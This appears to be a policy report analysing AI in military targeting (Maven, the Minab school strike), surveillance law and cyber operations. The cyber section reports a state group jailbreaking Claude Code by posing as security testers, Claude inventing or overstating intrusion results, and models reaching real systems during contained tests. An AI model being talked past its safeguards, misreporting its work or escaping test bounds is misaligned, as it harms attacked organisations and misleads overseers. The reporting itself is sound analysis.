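Any of several other changes could have raised the death toll without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not separate them from the rest.

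The study therefore cannot establish that Maven caused more deaths, and its author does not claim it does. It does more to weaken the claim that Maven protected civilians, because its figures show no sign of this. A fairer test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules of engagement, but only the Pentagon has the data to do this.

Until 2024, no American official had said publicly that AI had helped find the targets of particular strikes. That February, Airwars reports, CENTCOM's chief technology officer credited Maven's algorithms with identifying targets in Iraq. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

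### Speed in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, which gave Maven its main test in a large war. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the system's help. The strikes that day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. O'Connor puts the total at 13,000 targets after a month, while the Washington Institute, citing a CENTCOM fact sheet, says it took 38 days to reach that number. These figures imply an average of about 340 to 430 targets a day.

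Conley's example of the cockpit warnings is the most persuasive part of the case that AI helped. A pilot who learns of a missile battery after 20 minutes may already have flown over it, so a faster warning is valuable in itself. The mechanism is easy to believe, though the number of aircraft lost or hit with and without the tool would be stronger evidence. Cooper made the larger claim that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region and American interests.

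The strike totals alone don't show how much AI contributed. American officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for years and reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The first day's total therefore reflects a large stock of target files, aircraft and missiles as well as fast software. Measuring Maven's contribution would require knowing how many of those targets the same staff could have prepared without it.

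### The school in Minab

One of the sites hit on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two American cruise missiles killed 157 people there, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). It found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The local prosecutor put the death toll at 156, while *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 in March.

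The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November. In May, Cooper conceded that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, many of them to Bloomberg.

The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and its site had once been part of the compound. Amnesty International found from satellite images that a wall appeared between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. A 2018 image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that anyone could have looked the school up. American military records still listed the site as an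 IRGC facility.

Bloomberg reported that an analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system with no connection to the main intelligence database, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated calls to re-verify old intelligence before the strikes, according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026).

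Maven then included the site among its recommendations for the first day. No civilian-harm specialist looked at the site. Hegseth had ordered deep cuts to the offices that did this work, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

Officials who spoke to The New York Times in March thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human mistakes, as did Semafor's sources. Bloomberg's sources later described too much trust in Maven. These accounts are broadly compatible. People created the false record and failed to correct it, the software passed it on, and other people relied on the software for a check that it did not perform. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right,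 but human review offers little protection if the reviewer sees only the old record.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, it added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. It would have been useful to decide before the war who was responsible for that check, and any government that buys such a system should specify this in the contract.

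AI might have prevented the attack. Image software can compare photographs from 2013 and 2018 and detect a new wall, and it can do this across thousands of sites. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely get such features because they rarely ask for them. They may start asking, since TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir now emphasises civilian protection.

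### How much time a reviewer has

Human review can fail at this pace even when everybody does their job. Suppose 20 reviewers each work 12 hours on a list of 1,000 targets. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per target. If 1 percent of the records are out of date, the list contains 10 wrong sites, and all 10 will pass unless the reviewers catch them. Over 13,000 targets, the same rate would give 130 wrong sites. Most would probably be disused buildings, where a strike would waste a missile, but some could be schools.

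Fourteen minutes may be enough to confirm a well-known missile base, but not to order a new satellite image, compare it with the old one and ask a specialist about the result. Extra time doesn't necessarily help either, because a reviewer who spends an hour with a stale record and nothing to compare it with will still approve the target.

Suppose a proper check against new images takes 45 minutes. The team could do this for only 320 of the 1,000 targets, so it matters which ones it picks. If 150 records have not been confirmed for more than five years, and 9 of the 10 stale records are among them, checking all 150 would take 6,750 minutes and leave 9 minutes for each of the other 850. The reviewers would then have a good chance of catching those nine errors, with no additional staff and no delay.

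A commander could also postpone those 150 targets by a day or two. This would be a bad idea for mobile launchers, which may move in that time, but an entry that nobody has confirmed for five years usually concerns a building, which will not.

To find out whether reviewers are actually checking proposed targets, an official can ask for three numbers: the minutes per target on the busiest day, the share of proposed targets that reviewers rejected, and the age of the newest evidence in each approved file. If reviewers reject almost nothing on a day when they have a few minutes per target, they are probably approving targets without checking them.

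### What the strikes achieved

The United States wanted to compel Iran, and by that standard the campaign's results were disappointing. In June, Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded that the president had achieved none of his stated goals. Days later Trump accepted terms that left the Strait of Hormuz open, as it had been before the war, with no nuclear deal in place, according to Turse (2026), in *Trump Celebrates Achieving Absolutely Nothing in Iran*. Turse is a harsh critic of the war, but its later course does not contradict this assessment. By late November, O'Connor writes, Khamenei's son led Iran, which was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked using the strait, now effectively under blockade.

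In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was "mostly exhausted". Software that speeds up targeting is most useful when many known targets remain. Once forces have hit those targets, they need new intelligence or a political decision by the other side, which faster processing of old files does not provide.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven's users can see how many targets they have struck, but the system does not calculate whether striking another thousand will bring the other government closer to giving in. Feldstein mainly criticises the people who treated the number of targets struck as evidence that more strikes would do so.

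Iran's resistance does not prove that the AI was useless. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power failed "yet again". American bombers also ran short of good targets in Korea and Afghanistan, long before Maven. If bombing seldom makes a determined government yield, better targeting software could work as intended and still not change the result. The campaign might also have gone worse without the software, with more American aircraft lost.

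Still, the war is fairly strong evidence against the common hope that striking fast enough will shock an opponent into submission. The Americans killed Iran's leader and hit 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Iranian government was still fighting nine months later. Washington would have learned more about its progress from a weekly count of tankers passing safely through the Strait of Hormuz than from the number of targets struck.

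## Using AI for surveillance

The software that sorts drone footage for target analysts can also sort phone calls, emails, camera images and location records. States use it to watch foreign forces and agents, catch spies at home and control their own populations. One model can serve all these purposes, but some add much more strategic strength than others.

Until recently, a shortage of staff protected most people from surveillance even when an agency held their data. Listening to a million recorded five-minute calls would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for roughly 50 analysts. Software can transcribe the calls far faster, and a language model can then pick out the few in which someone seems to be arranging a shipment of missile parts, even if nobody says "missile".

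Models can also link records that have no name or number in common. Older programs, such as a Palantir tool that the American immigration agency ICE has used, mostly matched records by shared identifiers. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) cites studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles. The agents also identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details.

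Because AI can read text at so little cost, the main limits on an agency are the data it can get and the law on using it. Encryption still protects messages from a government with an excellent model. When a grand jury subpoenaed the messaging service Signal in October 2026, the company could supply only an account's creation date and last connection date, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). An agency may also need its AI supplier's consent, which was the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

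### Watching foreign forces and agents

Foreign surveillance has the clearest link to strategic strength. A government that sees an invasion force assembling can reinforce the border, and the attacker may call off a plan that depended on surprise. Surveillance also slows adversaries who evade it, for example by sending orders by courier.

The best-documented American programme operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence, estimates in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) that the programme had 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from the programme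 (Michigan Public, 2026). That is good evidence that the programme matters to American leaders, but it doesn't show how often the briefing changed a decision or how much of the material AI found.

AI is easier to trust for tracking military forces than for most surveillance because analysts can check many of its conclusions. If a model infers from intercepted messages that a regiment is moving to a new base, analysts can check satellite images of the base, but they can't check an inference about a person's intentions this way.

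### Catching spies at home

A state that catches foreign agents can better withstand pressure, because it keeps its war plans secret and its power stations free of saboteurs. But spies are hard to catch because they are very rare.

Suppose a country has 100 million people, of whom 1,000 are foreign agents, and a system examines everyone's travel, payments and messages. It catches 99 percent of the agents and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 990 agents but also about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. If investigators spend ten hours on each flag, they will need a million hours, or about 630 people working for a year, so the time analysts saved on reading will be needed for checking flags.

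To make the flags usable, investigators need further evidence that is common among agents, very rare among other people, and independent of the data behind the first flag. A hidden payment from a foreign intelligence service's front company might qualify. Suppose such a check confirms 90 percent of the flagged agents and wrongly confirms only 0.1 percent of the flagged innocent people. That would leave 891 agents and about 100 innocent people. A check that reused the same travel records would help much less, because a salesman whose trips looked suspicious the first time will look suspicious again.

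The agency could also start with fewer people. Suppose half of the agents are among one million people with access to secrets. The original system, with the same error rates, would then produce one correct flag in three:

| Method | Agents flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen 100 million people | 990 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| Screen 100 million, then apply an independent check | 891 | about 100 | 90% |
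| Screen only one million people with access to secrets | 495 | about 1,000 | 33% |

The narrow screen avoids searching 99 million people, but it misses the 500 agents outside the group, so an agency would still need informants and ordinary investigations to find them.

Real systems are unlikely to have error rates this low or this well known. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) points out that if a model flags someone who never carries out an attack, nobody can tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack. Similarly, an agency doesn't know how many spies it has missed. A supplier that advertises 99 percent accuracy should have to explain which spies it tested the system on and how it knew that the other people in the test were innocent.

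### American law in late 2026

Section 702 surveillance also collects Americans' messages. If a foreign target writes to someone in Chicago, the agency gets that message, and the FBI and other agencies can later search the database for the recipient's name without a warrant.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on June 12, 2026, but collection continues because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly approved the programme for another year in March. The approval runs through March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The government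 probably could not obtain such orders for some 350,000 targets.

Congress can restore Section 702 as it was, restore it with a warrant requirement for searches about Americans, or leave it to expire. Some supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, predicted "a very different 702" if the decision waits until then (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic, opposes renewal without major reforms. In mid-November it was still unclear whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

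A warrant requirement would protect only Americans. It would not help a German official who uses an American email service, so allied governments have their own reasons to encrypt sensitive messages and keep the keys.

Foreign surveillance would continue even if Section 702 expired. Executive Order 12333 allows agencies to collect data in bulk overseas without naming a target, and no court supervises them. According to Just Security, the NSA used one such programme to record virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept each for 30 days. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap left by Section 702. Expiry could therefore leave some surveillance with less judicial oversight.

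Agencies can also buy data. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, in *Chatrie*, the Court extended this protection to just a few hours of location data held by a technology company (NC Criminal Law, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). In both cases, the government had forced companies to hand over data, and Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026) notes that neither ruling settled whether the government may buy such records from a broker.

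Agencies take the position that they may buy personal data without a warrant. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. In 2024, the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, but the Senate did not take it up, and similar bills are pending. The public doesn't know how much data agencies buy, so *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) calls on Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose its purchases.

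The executive branch's own rules on AI are limited. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, forbids using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the ban may not cover purchased data. The memorandum ordered a more detailed policy within 90 days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* reports that the memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum and the accompanying framework, which had prohibited certain uses outright.

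### The arguments over wider use

Supporters of wider use argue that a warning is worthless if it sits unread in a database. In November, the country's top intelligence officials and the attorney general told Congress that delay in restoring Section 702 would endanger people at home and troops abroad. Bang and Gallagher note that purchased data can also yield valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals. Some people who want tighter rules accept much of this. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution*, by former government officials, calls Section 702 historically indispensable but urges Congress to ask about AI before renewing it.

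Critics can reply that these arguments mostly justify reading foreigners' messages, which a warrant requirement would not affect. The FBI used 7,413 search terms about Americans in 2025, and the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used 7,724. Both numbers are small compared with the 350,000 foreign targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) likewise argues that Congress can add safeguards while preserving the investigative uses.

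A strict warrant rule would, however, make it harder to warn the Americans in the database who are victims. The number of American identities that the NSA revealed to other agencies on request nearly doubled in 2025, to 24,487. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. An agency that wants to warn a power company can hardly show probable cause that the company did anything wrong. An exception for victims, or for people who consent to the search, would cover most such cases.

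The civil-liberties case rests partly on history. During the Vietnam War, an Army intelligence programme used some 1,500 agents to keep files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil-rights and anti-war activists. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that it had passed FISA in 1978 after revelations of abuses like these. The surveillance court has since found "persistent and widespread" FBI violations of the search rules, including searches about political donors and people arrested at protests. A government with the same intentions today could use AI and would need far fewer agents, which would leave fewer people who might refuse or talk to a journalist.

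Defenders of the programme say reform has worked. FBI searches about Americans fell 94 percent, from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. However, CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) finds that supporters and critics disagree about how to interpret the numbers.

AI makes the count of searches for particular Americans in Section 702 databases less informative. These searches usually use a name, email address or telephone number, but a language model searches by meaning. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, the model may return an American's messages although nobody entered that person's name. The count would then stay low while officials read more Americans' messages. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a law review article, examines the use of AI-enhanced search engines with Section 702 databases.

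AI weakens other protections in similar ways. Intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", but a model may work out the name from the context without anyone filing a request to reveal it. Agencies must normally delete unreviewed messages about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds an intelligence reason to keep them. Just Security warns that a model could draft thousands of these reasons for the official to sign.

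The security case for collecting foreigners' messages is therefore much stronger than the case for letting a model search those messages for Americans without a court's approval. Congress could also require agencies to report the number of Americans whose messages AI models retrieved, whether or not anyone searched for them by name. Software can log this automatically, so the cost should be modest.

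### China's control of its own population

China has gone much further in using AI on its own citizens. In *The Party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research centre often critical of Beijing, describes AI in policing, courts and prisons. It also describes language models that help the state monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which Chinese-speaking censors could not easily read. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned users with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, including one who had asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could not show that anyone built the system, so the proposal is evidence only of what an official or contractor wanted.

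The best evidence that the technology suppresses unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which matched records of protests with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition software. Purchases rose after unrest. People protest more on fine days, so the researchers used the weather to test whether the software worked. Fine weather led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the software than in places that had bought less. The companies that won these contracts also developed more commercial products and became more likely to export.

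People still protest despite the system. Crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns in November 2022, and the government abandoned the policy within weeks. Freedom House, an American organisation that tracks political freedom, recorded more than a thousand acts of dissent in the third quarter of 2025, many of them over wages and property. Few of these threatened the government, and early detection may be one reason they stayed small.

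China's surveillance of its population takes a great deal of labour and money. Minxin Pei, a political scientist, estimates in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that around one percent of the population, or more than ten million people, act as informants. The researcher Adrian Zenz calculated that China's domestic security spending in 2017 exceeded its defence budget by nearly a fifth, though the domestic figure includes ordinary policing. Surveillance also deprives officials of information, because people who know that the state reads their messages stop writing what they think. Officials may then learn that a policy is failing only when people protest.

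Whether this surveillance adds to strategic strength depends on how other governments respond to it. Keeping a ruling party in office doesn't by itself deter or compel other governments, but it helps the state withstand pressure from an adversary that hopes sanctions or a blockade will cause protests, because the adversary then has to expect a longer contest. The cameras also make it harder for a foreign intelligence officer to meet a source unseen. This is probably the clearest strategic benefit, but a state could get much of it by watching embassies, known intelligence officers and people with access to secrets, without monitoring 1.4 billion people.

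## Using AI in cyber operations

When an adversary encrypts its messages, an intelligence agency may try to break into the computers used to write and read them. Cyber operations include such break-ins, sabotage through a network, and defence against both. Many attacks rely on vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that could let an attacker, for example, read a file without the password. Others need only a stolen password or an insecure setting.

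AI can help with most of the work in cyber operations. To find a vulnerability, a model reads a program's code, picks out possible mistakes and runs the program to test them. It can also estimate how much damage an attacker could do with each flaw, which helps engineers decide what to repair first. It can then draft a correction for them to check. In an intrusion, AI agents can explore the network and sort the data they copy. Defenders use models to search connection logs for connections that look like an intruder's.

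### The Chinese campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had persuaded Claude to help by posing as employees of a security company testing defences.

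People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as what to steal, while Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. With that division of work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. In one stage, Claude worked for one to four hours and its human supervisor for two to ten minutes. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

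Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its account can't establish how many intrusions the same people would have managed without AI, or what the Chinese government learned from the stolen data. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools, which suggests that AI gave it cheap labour more than new techniques.

Relying on a hosted model also let the supplier, Anthropic, watch the attackers and ban their accounts, which it did over the following ten days. The group could have avoided this by using an open-weight model.

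### What Mythos and later models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than the older Opus 4.6 at turning a software flaw into an exploit, meaning a working attack. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already repaired. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced one 181 times. This skill matters in practice because attackers can still use a repaired flaw against anyone who has not installed the update.

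The same Anthropic researchers had Mythos look for unknown flaws. Copies of the model each searched a different file, and another copy checked whether the reported flaws were real and important. One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash computers remotely. The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, which any intelligence agency could afford. Professional reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases.

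Mythos also reduces the need for expertise. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. This ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, without specific training. ORF Middle East notes that only about 50 organisations could use the model at first.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, provides evidence from outside the company. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must take over without human help. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which imitates a weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes Cooling Tower, which simulates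 a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduced a much harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberate way in.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer build | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
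| May | Mythos Preview, newer build | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The UK institute that built the test had spent five months on it and expected it to last much longer. The model formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built its own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

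No security team was watching Zero Energy, so a real network would be harder to attack in at least one important way. Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended, as if they had already broken in. They still had to find their own way to the rest of the network.

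The institute tested the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result is a poor guide to what the public could do with the model. The result is more informative about what a government with a less restricted version could do.

Avoiding detection may be the weakest of the models' skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report on separate tests by the security company Irregular, gives the model a 100 percent success rate in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In evasion, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating of Astra as "Critical", which a model can reach by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets. The British institute thinks its results support the rating. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts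 as hardened, and by some definitions a network without a security team would be an easy target.

Tests of AI cyber capability go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A defence ministry that plans with last year's results will badly underestimate what attackers can do.

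A state that uses such agents also risks having them reach systems it did not intend to target. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during what should have been contained security tests. If a military agent accidentally entered the systems of another country's hospital or power grid, that country's government might take it for a deliberate attack.

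### Whether attack or defence gains

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run. They compare AI to fuzzers, programs that feed random input into software until it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but software makers now use them routinely to find flaws first. With AI, a company could go further and remove most flaws before it releases a program. The researchers concede that the transition may be "tumultuous".

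Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that attackers have the advantage for now. An attacking agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works and can try again if it fails, while a defending agent often has no such signal. The defending agent also works on live systems, where a bad fix could shut down a hospital, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. His argument applies more to automatic repairs than to searching for flaws, which a defender can do on a copy of the system.

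The record for 2026 fits both views. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had been recorded by mid-November and that the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Most of these flaws probably existed already, so finding them helps defenders if they are then fixed. Some large suppliers fix them quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The team behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, fixed more than a thousand in a month, as the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, noted in November (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

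Volunteers maintain much open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and they fix its flaws far more slowly than AI finds them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in such software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4 percent of the reported flaws had therefore been fixed.

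The gap between findings and fixes is also growing. In early September the ledger had 26,153 findings and 202 fixes (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Two months later it had 37,966 findings, most of them still unreported, and only 15 more fixes.

Human review is the bottleneck both for companies that use AI to find software flaws and for the maintainers who receive their reports. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had been able to check only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October. Maintainers then have to check them again. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming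 Findings* (2026). Even when a model correctly identifies a mistake in the code, the report can waste an engineer's time if no attacker could exploit the mistake.

The 4 percent repair rate is based on the ledger, which does not include all AI-found flaws. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits those that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners find in their own products and repair quietly. Many reports were also recent. Anthropic gives maintainers up to 135 days before it publishes the details, so anything it reported after mid-June was still within that period when VulnCheck counted. The ledger also does not record how many users have installed each fix.

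The share of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, but the total number of vulnerabilities has doubled, so the number known to be exploited has roughly doubled too. At that rate, 100,000 vulnerabilities would include 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 in the previous year's total.

Even this number is an uncertain measure of harm. It counts a flaw that criminals used against one shop the same as a flaw that a foreign service used against a whole government, and it leaves out any exploitation that nobody noticed. States probably do much of this unnoticed exploitation, since spies want to keep their access secret. Attackers will also exploit some of the flaws from 2026 for the first time in 2027. Neither the 1.4 percent nor the ledger shows whether an attacker used AI.

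Reports of actual attacks are more direct evidence. At the start of November, British experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements can be true if some attackers are using AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway. One of the AI tools used in these attacks was reportedly behind an October breach of the European Commission. The attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, and their agents were so noisy on a network that defenders could easily detect them, which fits Irregular's result on evasion. The NCSC warns that later tools may be stealthier.

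How much attackers gain from AI probably depends on how quickly the defender installs fixes. Suppose attackers used to need 20 days to work out an exploit from a published fix, and with AI they need one. An operator that takes 30 days to install the fix used to be exposed for 10 days and is now exposed for 29, while one that takes two days used to be safe and is now exposed for one day.

AI favours attackers at present, mostly against organisations that are slow to repair their systems. Power companies and hospitals are often among the slowest, because they can't easily take systems offline. Governments can do a lot to reduce this risk without a frontier model. The NCSC believes that established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. Frontier models still help defenders, but only if access to them is reliable. When the United States briefly barred foreigners from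 using Mythos in June 2026, Anthropic had to disable it and a second model for every user, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

An official who wants to know whether AI is making a network safer should ask for the median time between a serious flaw being reported and the fix being installed. The official should also consider hiring a team to attack the network with AI agents and timing how long the defenders take to notice.

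### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can report it to the maker or keep it for its own break-ins. Reporting it protects both the country's own users and the adversary. Keeping it preserves a way into the adversary's computers but leaves everyone at home exposed to anybody else who finds it. American agencies decide such cases in a committee, under rules the White House published in 2017. A 2021 Chinese rule requires companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within 48 hours, which can give the state early knowledge of them.

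In the best-known case of an agency keeping a software flaw secret, the NSA reportedly used a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows for years and warned Microsoft only after someone had stolen the exploit. Microsoft issued a fix in March 2017, and the thieves published the exploit in April. In May, hackers whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Many of the victims had not installed the fix.

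Keeping software flaws secret used to be fairly safe because other people seldom found the same ones. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of the underlying flaws within a year. At that rate, if an agency kept 100 flaws secret, outsiders would still not have found about 84 of them after three years. If searches with AI raised the rate to 40 percent, that number would fall to about 22.

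Nobody has measured the new rate, but it is very likely higher. A single run that cost less than $50 found the OpenBSD flaw, so any agency that had been keeping the flaw secret lost it. Keeping the best models to itself would not protect an agency from such losses for long. In July the AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models were only four to five months behind the frontier on narrow cyber tasks, though it compared them with models from before Mythos.

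The slow repairs in Anthropic's ledger suggest that many flaws remain usable for months after someone else finds them. But those months are the worst for a state that kept a flaw secret, because its own computers have the flaw too and it no longer knows who else can exploit it. AI therefore reduces the benefit of keeping a flaw secret and increases the risk.

An agency with a good model can find new flaws to replace the ones it loses. It might then report more of them, since it could expect to find another way in when it needed one. But defenders are searching the same software, so the remaining flaws in a well-maintained program should become harder to find. A flaw in old industrial equipment that nobody can update, though, may stay useful for decades even if everyone knows about it.

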